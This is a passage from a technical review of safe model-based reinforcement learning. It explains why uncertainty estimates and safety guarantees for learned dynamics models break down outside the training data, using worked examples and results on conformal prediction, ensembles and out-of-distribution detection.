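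The agent cannot calculate C either. It has no access to Δ, so MACURA uses ensemble disagreement instead. The agent also cannot observe when the real rollout would have left the region, so MACURA stops when the simulated rollout leaves it. In experiments, MACURA learned substantially faster than MBPO and another model-based method on most of the simulated robots, and it often ended with a better policy than SAC, which uses no model. These results support the method of choosing where to use the model, but not the guarantee.

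### Guaranteed improvement with a known model

*Learning model predictive control* (Rosolia and Borrelli, 2018) presents a controller whose performance is guaranteed never to get worse from one attempt to the next. The controller repeats the same task from the same starting state, and records every state it visits on a successful run along with the cost of finishing from there. On the next run, it plans a few steps ahead, requires each plan to end in a recorded state, and adds that state's recorded cost to the cost of the plan.

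Suppose a controller tries to minimize the number of steps, and its first run takes 12. On the second run, it finds a three-step route to a state that it previously reached after five. The first run took seven more steps from there, so the controller can plan to finish in ten. Every later plan in the second run can continue the previous one, so the run never takes more than ten steps. If the controller had found no shortcut, it could have repeated the first run.

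UPSi's terminal set grows in a similar way, and Frauenknecht and colleagues cite Rosolia and Borrelli as the inspiration. But Rosolia and Borrelli's proof requires an exact model and no noise. With a learned model, the system may miss the recorded state, and the remaining cost from where it ends up is unknown. UPSi's tube is meant to handle such misses, which is why expanding the terminal set requires the noise, mean and improvement assumptions. Even then, a larger terminal set only gives the filter more plans to choose from, which does not ensure that the agent's policy earns more reward.

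### Improvement on average

Many proofs establish a weaker claim than improvement in every episode. Wendl and colleagues bound SOOPER's *cumulative regret*, the sum over all episodes of how far its return falls short of the best safe policy's. If this sum were 10√N after N episodes, the average shortfall per episode would be 1 after 100 episodes and 0.1 after 10,000. An episode could still be worse than the one before, which leaves room for exploration.

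To raise the return, SOOPER trains its exploring policy inside the model. A simulated run ends whenever the cautious policy would have to take over, and the agent then receives a pessimistic estimate of the cautious policy's return. The agent therefore learns to avoid takeovers when doing so gives a higher return.

The theory behind SOOPER has the same difficulty with long horizons as the return bounds. Its penalty on uncertainty is proportional to γ/(1 − γ), and the penalties add up over the run. With γ = 0.99, four state variables, a noise standard deviation of 0.1, a maximum cost of 1 per step, a kernel that never exceeds 1, and βₙ = 4.8, an epistemic uncertainty of 0.001 adds about 14 to the estimated cost of each step. That comes to about 1,400 over the run, although the real total cannot exceed 100. With penalties this large, the cautious policy would be in control almost all the time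 until the model became extremely certain.

Wendl and colleagues found that SOOPER was substantially safer and earned higher returns than the other methods they tested in simulated benchmarks, and they also used it on real hardware. Their proofs require a known bound on the norm of the dynamics, known limits on how fast the dynamics can change, and confidence sets that all contain the true dynamics. None of these conditions has been established for the neural networks used in the experiments.

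## Why the guarantees end where the training data end, and what can replace them

SOOPER's proofs, like most of the guarantees so far, require the engineer to know something about the system in advance. This knowledge matters most in states where the agent has no data, because nothing else constrains the model there. A learning agent often reaches such states, because every change in its policy can take it to new ones.

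### Three ways the data can stop matching the system

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions in which a model was trained and those in which the agent uses it. In an *input shift*, which statisticians call covariate shift, the agent encounters different states and actions, but the system still follows the same rule. For example, a drone that has only flown slowly may start to fly fast. The noise and mean assumptions can then fail at the new inputs while still holding at the old ones.

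In a *rule shift*, the system itself changes, for example because a motor wears out. The mean assumption can then fail even where data are plentiful, and the noise assumption can fail if the system becomes noisier. Retraining does not immediately help, because it mixes old data with new. Suppose a push used to change a cart's speed by 1.0 and now changes it by 0.6. A model fitted by least squares to 900 old transitions and 100 new ones predicts 0.96. The predictions of ensemble members trained on resampled data differ by only about 0.004, although they are wrong by about 0.36. The improvement assumption can therefore fail too.

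The third kind of shift comes from the agent's own learning. When the system's rule stays fixed, a new policy causes an input shift. The new inputs are not a random selection, because the agent searches for high predicted returns, which leads it towards states where the model is too optimistic. This happens again after every policy update. New data come only from the states that the latest policy visits, so the model may not improve elsewhere, although the improvement assumption requires it to.

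If other people or machines react to the agent, a new policy can also change the rule. Ganguly and colleagues give the example of a car merging into a busy lane. If the car merges aggressively, another driver may block it, and if it hesitates, others may speed up and close the gap. A model trained on one style of merging has no data on how drivers respond to the other.

### What a low average error guarantees

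Convergence theorems for learned models usually bound the average error over the training distribution. To carry such a bound over to new inputs, one needs the *density ratio* w(x), which is how much more common the input x is in the new setting than in training. The average error in the new setting equals the training average of w(x) times the error at x. If w(x) never exceeds B, then

average error on new inputs ≤ B × average error on training inputs

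Suppose the average squared error in training is 0.01. If no input is more than ten times as common in the new setting as in training, the average there is at most 0.1. It reaches 0.1 if all the error lies at inputs that have become exactly ten times as common. If the new setting includes inputs that never occur in training, no finite factor limits how much more common an input can become, so there is no such bound on the average error.

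Neither a better learning method nor more data from the same range can restore the guarantees outside that range. Suppose all the data lie between −1 and 1, and two systems both follow x² there. Beyond 1, one continues as x² and the other stays at 1. Both systems produce the same data with the same probability, so no method can tell them apart. At x = 2 their true means are 4 and 1, and any prediction is wrong by at least 1.5 for one of them. Likewise, if the noise variance is 0.01 inside the range and could be either 0.01 or 1 outside it, only an estimate of at least 1 avoids understating it in both cases.

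Even when B is finite, it can exaggerate the problem. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) considers a group that makes up 0.05% of the training data but about 1% of the new population. The density ratio is about 21 within the group and 0.99 outside it. A model that is wrong about everyone in the group and right about everyone else has an error rate of 0.05% in training and about 1% in the new population, which is a 21-fold increase but still low. The paper therefore replaces the largest ratio with the average ratio over the 5% of new inputs where it is highest. That average is only 5.2, which gives much tighter guarantees for intervals that are allowed to miss 5% of outcomes. It helps less with a safety proof, because an agent's search could lead straight to the rare group.

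Changes in policy can make the density ratio grow quickly. If the new policy always takes an action that the old one took 10% of the time, the ratio for that action is 10. For a sequence of three such actions, it is 1,000. If the old policy never took the action, the ratio is unbounded, which is one reason to include some random actions when collecting data.

### What models predict far from the data

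A Gaussian process returns to its prior far from its data. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the length-scale is 0.5, and the agent has measured a value of 1 at input 0 with noise variance 0.01. At a distance of 0.5, the predicted mean is 0.60 and the standard deviation is 0.80. At a distance of 1.5, the mean is 0.01 and the standard deviation is almost exactly 1. Many dynamics models predict the change in the state, so a mean of zero is a prediction that the state will stay the same.

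That prediction is usually biased, but the model's uncertainty estimate is also high. UPSi's certainty ratio would be about 0.01, which excludes the state from the certain set. However, the reliability of this warning depends on the prior, because the standard deviation would still be 1 if the true value were 20. A model with constant noise also keeps its noise estimate at 0.01 everywhere, even where nobody has measured the noise.

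Neural networks usually do not return to a prior. Many are built from *rectified linear units* (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides its input space into finitely many regions and is linear, apart from a constant, within each. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a straight path outwards from the origin eventually enters a region it never leaves. From there on, the network's output changes linearly along the path.

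This makes classifiers overconfident. A classifier gives each class a score and converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. If there are two classes and their scores differ by 2, the favoured class gets a probability of 88%. If the difference grows in proportion to distance, then at five times the distance it is 10 and the probability is 99.995%. Hein and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on the network's slopes, confidence approaches 100% in almost every direction as distance grows. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common remedy for overconfidence, only increases the distance at which this happens. The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a limited range, and physical limits on a machine's state would restrict the theorem in the same way.

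The straight-line result covers every output of a ReLU network, including the means and variances in a dynamics model. Engineers often have the network output the logarithm of the variance to keep the variance positive. If that logarithm follows a straight line, the variance shrinks towards zero or grows exponentially. This probably explains why Chua and colleagues saw variances collapse or explode on unfamiliar states, since smooth variants of ReLU behave almost the same way far from the training data. Their clamp makes the variance level off instead. With or without the clamp, the noise estimate on unfamiliar states depends on the network's design and the slope left by training, not on evidence about the noise.

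A noise estimate that grows exponentially can even bring distant states back into the certain set. Suppose the true mean at distance r is r², and the three members of an ensemble predict r, 1.2r and 1.4r, each with a noise variance of 0.3·e^(r/2).

| Distance r | Error of the average prediction | Epistemic standard deviation | Estimated noise variance | Certainty ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.95 |
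| 4 | 11.2 | 0.65 | 2.2 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 88 | 1.6 | 45 | 0.94 |

With a threshold of 0.9, the state at distance 4 lies outside the certain set, but the state at distance 10 lies inside it. The certainty test is supposed to exclude states like the second one, so it would have failed here. UPSi would probably still reject a plan that went there, because the large noise estimate would make the tube too wide.

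Hein and colleagues show that radial basis function networks, which add up bumps centred on the training points, give all classes nearly equal probabilities far from the data. They also trained ReLU networks to give low-confidence predictions on images of random noise. This lowered the networks' confidence on noise and on unrelated sets of photographs, with similar accuracy on the original task. For regression, Detlefsen and colleagues made the variance move to a preset value away from the data. These methods let designers choose the uncertainty far from the data instead of leaving it to accident, but designers have no data there to guide the choice.

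### When Bayesian averaging does worse than one network

Averaging over many plausible networks can be much less accurate than using a single network when the inputs differ from the training data. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) compares a network with the most probable weights, which is roughly what ordinary training produces, with an average over networks sampled from the posterior. On ordinary photographs, averaging improved accuracy by more than 5 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average was right 44% of the time, compared with 69% for the single network.

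The cause is the weights that the training data do not constrain. In a standard set of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are black (zero) in every image. The weights attached to those pixels have no effect on predictions for these images, so their posterior equals their prior. If noise later brightens the corners, the Bayesian average includes many networks that multiply this noise by random weights drawn from the prior. The single most probable network, by contrast, ignores the corners, because the prior favours small weights and the most probable value for these weights is zero.

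Suppose a single unit outputs max(0, x₁ + w₂x₂), where x₂ was zero throughout training and w₂ has a standard Gaussian prior. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, the most probable network has w₂ = 0 and predicts 1, while the Bayesian average is 1.76. Positive values of w₂ can raise the output without limit, but negative values cannot push it below zero, so their effects don't cancel. If x₂ is irrelevant, the average is wrong by 0.76. Gaussian process regression avoids this problem because the effects of random weights do cancel in models that are linear in their parameters.

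Izmailov and colleagues prove that the same thing happens whenever the training inputs satisfy a linear relationship. For example, if a robot's two wheels always turned at the same speed in training, the data would not constrain how the network responds to a difference between their speeds.

For a safety filter, though, the single network may be more dangerous than the posterior. If x₂ does matter, the single network ignores it and gives no warning. The posterior predictions in the example have a standard deviation of about 2.1, which would warn the filter regardless of whether x₂ matters. The comparisons by Izmailov and colleagues concern accuracy, and a less accurate model can still give better estimates of its uncertainty.

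Deep ensembles did well in these tests because they average several networks that have each learned to ignore the unconstrained inputs, but ignoring those inputs also removes the networks' disagreement about them. In the earlier example of an ensemble whose second input was always zero in training, each member kept its random starting weight on that input, so the members disagreed when it changed. If training also shrinks unused weights by 0.1% per step, less than 1% of the starting value remains after 5,000 steps, and the members agree almost perfectly when that input changes. The weight penalty that makes an ensemble accurate under this kind of shift can therefore put unfamiliar states into its certain set.

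Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior with little variance in directions where the training inputs barely vary. This prior made Bayesian networks much more accurate under distribution shift, often about as accurate as deep ensembles, but did not fully solve the problem. It assumes that those directions do not matter, so when they do, it too weakens the warning that the uncertainty estimate should give.

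### Known limits on how the system can change

A guarantee can extend beyond the data if the engineer knows how fast the true mean can change from one state to another. Suppose the engineer knows the mean at one state to within 0.05, and it changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. At a distance of 0.1, the engineer knows the mean to within 0.25, but at a distance of 1, only to within 2.05. Chowdhury and Gopalan's formula for βₙ similarly relies on a known bound on the function's norm. Both bounds must come from outside the data. They also describe a fixed system, so they don't protect against a rule shift.

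Over several steps, such limits can become too loose to use. Ganguly and colleagues prove a bound on regret that contains a factor Cᴴ, where H is the number of steps in an episode and C depends on how fast the dynamics, the uncertainty estimate and the two policies can change. If each of these changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, C is about 6.9, and Cᴴ is about 250 million for an episode of only ten steps.

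### Conformal prediction with a known density ratio

*Conformal prediction* turns a model's past errors into intervals without assuming the model is accurate. In the simplest form, an engineer collects 99 held-out transitions, ranks the absolute errors and uses the 90th smallest as the half-width of every interval. If the next transition comes from the same distribution as those 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The interval therefore contains the outcome with at least 90% probability.

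This argument fails when the input distribution shifts, because the old errors no longer represent the new ones. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) corrects for the shift by weighting each error in proportion to the density of new inputs divided by the density of training inputs, evaluated at that error's input. It proves that the weighted intervals have the intended coverage if this ratio is known and every kind of new input could have occurred in training.

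The method was tested on 1,503 measurements of the sound produced by aircraft wing sections, with five inputs. The test data were resampled with known weights to create a shift, and the experiment was repeated on 5,000 random splits. Ordinary 90% intervals contained 90.2% of outcomes without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighting by the true ratio raised coverage under the shift to 90.8%, although it varied more from split to split.

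The extra variation arises because a few heavily weighted errors dominate the calculation. Tibshirani and colleagues measure this with the *effective sample size*, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. If 90 errors have weight 0.5 and ten have weight 5, the effective sample size of these 100 errors is 95²/272.5, or about 33.

The intervals also become infinitely wide when a new input is too unusual. The method gives the new input its own weight and treats its unknown error as infinite. In the same example, an input with weight 5 has 5% of the total weight, so a 90% interval is still finite, but an input with weight 20 has 17%, and the interval then covers every possible outcome. An infinite interval is useless for planning, but it is correct when the data cannot support a narrower one.

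In practice, engineers have to estimate the density ratio from a large sample of inputs from the new setting, though they do not need the outcomes. An agent that has not yet tried its new policy has no such sample, and a simulated one would come from the model whose accuracy is in question. The more recent method in *KMM-CP* (2026) also requires every new input to be possible under the old distribution. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) extends the weighting to *label shift*, in which outcomes become more or less frequent but the distribution of inputs for each outcome stays the same. This covers one special kind of rule shift, again if the ratio is known.

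Even with the right ratio, the 90% coverage is an average over all the calibration samples an engineer might have drawn. Pournaderi points out that about half of large calibration samples produce intervals that miss too often, even without a shift. An engineer who wants 95% confidence that a particular set of intervals misses at most 5% of outcomes must widen them. If the density ratio can be as high as 4, a simple bound needs at least 9,600 calibration points to give a usable interval. A sharper bound reduces this to 1,100.

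The intervals also cannot directly replace UPSi's assumptions about the noise and the mean. Their coverage is averaged over new inputs, so they can reach the stated coverage overall and still fail almost always in some region. They cover noise and bias together, whereas UPSi's tube needs a separate bound on each.

### Adaptive conformal prediction

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a method in 2021 that needs no density ratio and tolerates any kind of shift. It adjusts the width of its intervals after every outcome. Let aₜ be the miss rate that the method aims for at step t. To achieve 10% misses in the long run, it updates

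aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + g(0.1 − missₜ)

where missₜ is 1 if the interval missed the outcome and 0 otherwise, and g is a small step size. A miss lowers aₜ, which widens the next interval, and a hit narrows it slightly. If aₜ falls to zero or below, the interval covers everything.

With g = 0.01 and a starting value of 0.1, the actual miss rate is certain to be within 9.1 percentage points of the target after 1,000 steps and within 0.91 points after 10,000. The guarantee holds whatever the system does, even if an adversary controls it.

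The guarantee is so general because it concerns only the long-run average. In the example, each miss lowers aₜ by 0.009, so the method could miss 12 times in a row before its interval covers everything. But UPSi's argument for persistent feasibility fails if the state leaves the predicted region even once. The interval also widens only after a miss, which is acceptable for forecasting electricity demand but not for keeping a drone away from a wall.

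### Recalibration with new data

If the agent can collect outcomes in the new setting, the engineer can check the old model against them and correct its intervals. Suppose the normalised squared error q, which should average 1 for one state variable, averages 3 on new transitions. Multiplying every predicted variance by 3 brings the average back to 1. Unlike weighting, this rescaling can correct the average even after a rule shift.

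A single factor cannot correct every region, because the average of q can be acceptable even when the variance is too small in some states. A separate factor for each region would help, but each region would need enough new data.

Recalibration can also hide bias. If the mean prediction has become wrong by the same amount in every state, recalibration will raise the predicted variance to match the larger errors. The new variance is right for one step, but over a rollout the bias is modeled as independent noise at each step, so the model understates the total error, as in the earlier example with a hidden variable. Averaging the signed errors would reveal the bias.

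The corrected intervals are valid only while the new setting lasts. The agent must also survive there long enough to gather the data needed for recalibration, so recalibration cannot protect it on its first visit.

### Priors that depend on the new inputs

In standard Bayesian inference, a new input does not change the posterior over a network's weights. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, argue that it should, because an unusual input suggests that the learned relationship may not hold. Their method, VIDS, uses a prior over the weights that depends on both the training inputs and the new one. Because the shifted data are not available in advance, VIDS creates artificial shifts by drawing many small samples from the training data, some of which differ quite a lot from the whole by chance. It then learns a posterior that works well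 across all the samples.

Slavutsky and Blei prove that, with enough samples, at least one will probably resemble the new setting. The proof divides the inputs into bins and assumes that every bin in the new setting also contains training data. They remove bins that have none and apply the theorem to the rest, so the guarantee ends where the density-ratio bound does. With ten bins and a total difference of 0.5 allowed between the two distributions, the proof's formula also requires more than 10¹⁵ samples, while the experiments used 10 or 30.

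The method did better in experiments than this suggests. In one, the true relationship was a straight line with noise that grew with x. The training inputs ranged from 0 to 0.5 and the test inputs from 0 to 1. VIDS had a typical error of 0.068, versus 0.081 for the best of three other methods, and it was the only one whose intervals widened in the right way. Half of the test inputs lay outside the training range, so this result depends on the line and the growth in noise continuing unchanged beyond that range. VIDS also had the highest accuracy in six image-classification tests and the lowest or nearly lowest error on three regression datasets. These real-data results show better predictions, but not whether the stated uncertainty was large enough.

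### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

If no model can be trusted beyond its training data, an agent could try to recognise when it has moved outside them, which is called *out-of-distribution detection*. A detector learns only from familiar inputs and must then separate them from unfamiliar ones. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows that no method can do this in general, even with unlimited data.

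Part of the reason is that the same input can sometimes come from either the familiar or the unfamiliar distribution. A detector will be wrong about such inputs some of the time, and the best compromise depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, which familiar data do not show. But Fang and colleagues also proved impossibility results for distributions that never overlap. Detectors made from fully connected networks can succeed across all such distributions only if there are finitely many possible inputs. This condition fails for a robot whose inputs include position and speed, because these can take infinitely many values.

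Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended the impossibility results to detectors that only have to rank familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones. The extension matters for ensemble disagreement, which engineers often defend as a way to rank inputs even when its size is wrong. The results do not rule out success in particular cases, such as when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that different situations need different detectors.

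*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthens the negative result by showing that every possible detector can fail on non-overlapping distributions, even if it can collect as much familiar data as it needs. The paper also identifies conditions that make detection possible, such as a known minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, or a smoothly changing density for either distribution.

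If the minimum distance τ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is known, a detector can accept every input within τ of a recorded one and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it wrongly rejects fewer familiar ones as data accumulate. However, it can need a lot of data. The drone model has 16 inputs, and if each ranges from 0 to 1 and τ is 0.1, covering the whole space takes more than 10¹⁶ recorded inputs. Real flights occupy a much smaller part of that space. The detector also relies on a gap between familiar and unfamiliar states, which a robot rarely has. For example, a robot's speed increases continuously from values it has often reached to values it never has.

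A model can also be right on unfamiliar inputs and wrong on familiar ones, so detecting unfamiliar inputs is not enough to detect wrong predictions. Slavutsky and Blei give the example of a classifier that has to find the boundary between two classes. If all its training data lie near the boundary, it will do well on distant inputs that it has never seen, but if all the data lie at the extremes, it may do badly in between. After a rule shift, the inputs look familiar but the predictions are wrong. Any test based only on states and actions would miss the worn motor in the earlier example. Detecting it requires comparing predicted outcomes with actual ones.

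## Measured failures under distribution shift

Researchers can train a model on one kind of data, test it on another, and compare its predictions with the actual outcomes. Most such experiments use images, medical records or text, and only a few involve robots. They also tend to measure the model's total uncertainty. If its intervals are too narrow, either the variance was too low or the mean was biased, and researchers can't tell which from coverage alone.

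### Confidence on corrupted data

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, trained classifiers on several kinds of data and then altered the test data by increasing amounts. They distorted photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. In records of online adverts, they replaced a growing share of the entries with random ones. They measured *calibration error*, the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. If a classifier is 80% sure of a group of answers and 67% of them are right, the gap for that group is 13 percentage points.

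The table gives the calibration error, in percentage points, at the median and then the 75th percentile of the altered datasets. Recalibration here means dividing the classifier's scores by a constant chosen on unaltered held-out data.

| Method | CIFAR-10 photographs | ImageNet photographs | Adverts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 12.7 / 28.8 | 10.2 / 16.4 | 9.7 / 13.5 |
| Single network, recalibrated | 4.9 / 18.0 | 7.2 / 12.9 | 11.3 / 14.9 |
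| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4 / 17.4 | 4.3 / 10.9 | 8.5 / 11.6 |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7 / 11.0 | 3.2 / 5.3 | 10.0 / 14.1 |

Recalibration worked well on unaltered photographs but helped less as the distortions grew, and on the altered adverts it made calibration worse. Ganguly and colleagues suggest recalibration as a way to satisfy the calibrated-model assumption, so these results weaken the case for that assumption in neural networks.

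Ensembles performed best on the shifted photographs. Single networks with twice as many filters did no better than the originals, so the ensembles' advantage did not come from size alone. Five members gave most of the benefit of larger ensembles. On the adverts, the ensemble was more accurate than a single network under most of the alterations, but no better calibrated. An ensemble that performs well on blurred photographs may therefore perform badly under another kind of shift.

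Ovadia and colleagues also trained classifiers on DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria and tested them on a mixture that included 60 unfamiliar classes. Ensembles did best, but fewer than 65% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were right.

### Prediction intervals on new kinds of images

Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, ran a similar comparison for models that predict a number from an image. They first adjusted every method's 90% intervals to contain exactly 90% of outcomes on held-out data from the training distribution. On test data without a shift, the intervals also contained very close to 90% of outcomes.

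In one task, networks counted cells in synthetic microscope images. The training images showed 50 to 150 cells and the test images 1 to 200. The intervals of a five-member probabilistic ensemble contained only about 59% of the true counts. Each time the researchers widened the range of cell counts in the test images, coverage fell.

If the errors were Gaussian and equally large everywhere, 59% coverage would mean that the predicted standard deviation was half the true one, or that the mean was off by about 1.4 standard deviations. But the errors probably varied in size, because about half of the test images had cell counts outside the training range. If coverage stayed at 90% for images within that range, it was about 28% for the rest.

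Six datasets of real images included different amounts of shift:

| Prediction | Change between training and test | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth of a region, from satellite images | Different African countries | 82–89% |
| Size of a brain tumour | Different scans from the same collection | 82–89% |
| Volume of a heart chamber | Contracted hearts, then expanded ones | 60–80% |
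| Size of a skin lesion | Austria, then Australia | At most about 82% |
| Area of cell nuclei in tissue | Different hospitals | Mostly 55–70% |
| Area of buildings, from the air | American cities, then rural Europe | At most about 81% |

None of the five basic methods, which included ensembles and conformal prediction, reached 90% on any of these datasets. Conformal prediction's guarantee requires training and test data from the same distribution. Gustafsson and colleagues warn that such guarantees may "instill a false sense of security".

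### Refusing to answer

Gustafsson and colleagues also let networks withhold predictions for images that looked unfamiliar. They fitted a simple density model to each network's internal features for the training images. The network then made a prediction only if a new image's features were more likely under the density model than those of the least likely 5% of held-out images.

This worked almost perfectly on the synthetic images. In the cell-counting task, a single probabilistic network's coverage rose from 54% to 89% when the test kept only 54% of the images. By these figures, the network's intervals would have contained the true count in only about 13% of the rejected images, so the test removed most of the failures.

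The test did much worse on the real images. For the heart volumes, it rejected 29% of the images, but coverage rose only from 73% to 75%. The intervals for the rejected images would have contained the true value about 68% of the time, so the test did little to pick out the images where the model was wrong. Gustafsson and colleagues suggest that real images may need a better density model, but they don't explain the difference.

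Using the network's own predicted variance to decide when to answer barely helped. Ensemble disagreement did worse than the density model in most cases. These results matter for UPSi because its certainty score uses only predicted variances and disagreement.

### Coverage in newer tests

Newer methods have not removed the problem. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) compares methods on seven engineering datasets under no shift, a soft shift and a hard shift. Without a shift, four conformal methods came close to their intended coverage, and none averaged below 94.6% on any dataset. Deep ensembles, Bayesian networks and Monte Carlo dropout averaged 96% coverage and never fell below 92%.

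Coverage fell under the soft shift and fell much further under the hard one, where no method that had to answer every time kept its intended coverage. Without a shift, the methods' intervals did not differ significantly in quality (p = 0.23), so testing only on familiar data would have given an engineer little basis for choosing a method.

Failures can be even larger on medical data. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tests five classifiers for chronic kidney disease, using conformal prediction with a target of 90% coverage. Four of the five met the target on test data from the original source, but coverage was between 21% and 25% on patients from the demonstration version of a hospital database.

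Choosing one of the two diagnoses at random would have given 50% coverage. One possible explanation for the lower coverage is that the classifiers gave almost everyone the same diagnosis, in a group where most people had the other one. A demonstration sample is weak evidence about hospitals in general, but it shows that coverage can fall far below the guaranteed level.

Conformal methods fail when errors grow beyond those in the calibration data. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses the COVID-19 pandemic as a test case. In the tasks where these methods failed catastrophically, the old and new distributions of error scores differed by 0.68 to 0.96, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means completely separate. A value of 0.96 could mean that 2% of the old scores exceed some threshold but 98% of the new ones do. An interval based on the old scores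 would then miss almost every outcome.

Weighting the old errors by a density ratio can restore coverage, but only where the old data include the new kinds of inputs. *Conformal Coverage Guarantees for Any Video Temporal Grounder* (2026) tests this on software that finds the moment in a video matching a written description. In transfers between two datasets, weighting fully restored coverage in one direction and did nothing in the other. The same would happen if one dataset had only short videos and the other had both short and long ones. An engineer could reweight the mixed dataset to resemble the short videos, but no weighting of short videos can represent long ones.

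*Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) separates an ensemble's uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts, which coverage tests do not do. The table shows its results for a deep ensemble on three classification datasets. The paper measures uncertainty as entropy rather than variance, but the two parts still add up to the total.

| Dataset | Aleatoric, familiar data | Aleatoric, shifted data | Epistemic, familiar data | Epistemic, shifted data |
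|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records) | 0.264 | 0.222 | 0.027 | 0.031 |
| Breast cancer | 0.026 | 0.014 | 0.007 | 0.009 |
| Third dataset | 0.316 | 0.334 | 0.007 | 0.017 |

Disagreement rose under the shift in every case, as it should, but usually by very little. In the first two datasets, aleatoric uncertainty fell by more than epistemic uncertainty rose, so the ensemble's total uncertainty was lower on unfamiliar data. If the shifted cases were not easier to classify, the ensemble underestimated their inherent randomness, which is the classification equivalent of violating the noise assumption.

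Dividing the aleatoric part by the total, as UPSi does with variances, gives a certainty ratio. Under shift, the average ratio falls, as it should, from 0.91 to 0.88 on the census records and from 0.98 to 0.95 on the third dataset. A threshold of 0.9 would have separated the familiar and shifted averages only on the census records, and only narrowly. Individual cases vary around these averages, so a filter with that threshold would still have accepted some shifted records and rejected some familiar ones.

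### Rollouts that drift back to familiar states

A dynamics model can also fail under distribution shift because its predictions become its next inputs. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht et al., 2026) studies this in models that learn from images. The same group's Infoprop and UPSi instead use models of directly measured states, such as joint angles and speeds.

An image-based model compresses each camera image into a *latent state*, a list of numbers that summarises the situation, and learns to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. Berger and colleagues tested two versions of the *recurrent state-space model*, the type used in the Dreamer agent. The random part of the model follows Gaussian distributions in one version and consists of discrete categories in the other.

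The experiments used four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making three robots run or hop. Agents were trained on each task for a million steps, with five random seeds. An ensemble of five networks was also trained to predict the next latent state, and epistemic uncertainty was measured by how much their predictions differed.

For each trained agent, they collected 50-step trajectories from 1,000 random starting states. They compared two main kinds:

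- In an *imagined rollout*, the model sees no new images after the start and feeds its own predictions back in. Dreamer trains its policy on rollouts like these.
- In an *observation-corrected rollout*, the model predicts only one step at a time, and each prediction starts from a latent state updated with the latest image.

To test the effect of unfamiliar starting points, the experiment used the ten states with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest from each agent's trajectories, with ten rollouts of each kind from every selected state. A decoder converted the latent states into body positions, and a simulator ran the same actions from the same start. The distance between the predicted and simulated positions was the model's true error.

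Error accumulated in imagined rollouts from both familiar and unfamiliar starts, but disagreement did not rise with it. Disagreement stayed low throughout the rollouts from familiar starts. It began high in those from unfamiliar starts but quickly fell to the same low level, while the error remained high.

Berger and colleagues explain this by *attractor behaviour*, the tendency of a model's rollouts to drift towards latent states that are common in its training data. Suppose a fallen robot stays at a distance of 3 from the region of familiar states. If the model halves this distance at every step, it predicts distances of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375, so its error rises from 1.5 to 2.25 and then 2.625. If disagreement is a tenth of the predicted distance, it falls from 0.15 to about 0.04 over the same three steps.

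The ensemble may even be right about what follows each predicted state. A robot that is running normally will probably keep running, and all five networks were trained on many examples of this. But their agreement gives no information about whether the real robot is running, because an ensemble that receives only the latest predicted state cannot detect that an earlier prediction was wrong.

The drift also affected predicted rewards. Berger and colleagues compared the reward the model predicted at each step with the reward the same actions earned in the simulator. Predictions were accurate in observation-corrected rollouts but systematically too high in imagined ones. A well-trained agent spends much of its time succeeding, so the familiar region appears to overlap with successful behaviour, and a rollout that drifts back there tends to have a high predicted reward. The policy had also learned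 from imagined rollouts, so ordinary model exploitation may explain part of the overestimate.

The mean assumption fails here inside what a disagreement test would treat as the certain set. A rule that stops a rollout at the first sign of high disagreement could still catch the unfamiliar starts, because their disagreement is high at the beginning, but it would miss errors that build up from familiar starts. Infoprop's limit on accumulated uncertainty might eventually stop those rollouts, but the accumulated uncertainty would include few of the errors that had built up.

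For contrast, Berger and colleagues examined a probabilistic ensemble of the kind Infoprop uses, trained on directly measured states of a similar running robot. When predictions started from an unfamiliar state, they became unstable, and disagreement among the ensemble's members stayed high as the error grew. An error in such a model tends to push the next prediction further from the data, where disagreement is higher. High disagreement is therefore a warning of error in the ensemble, but the image-based model suppresses it.

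An earlier test by Frauenknecht and colleagues supports this view of directly measured states. They trained an ensemble on a pendulum with known dynamics, so they could compute the model's true error throughout the state space. The training data formed a spiral, and both the error and the ensemble's disagreement were low near it and generally rose with distance. Excluding states with high disagreement therefore left a region where the model was accurate. But a pendulum has only two state variables, and the researchers assumed the networks had enough capacity to represent its dynamics.

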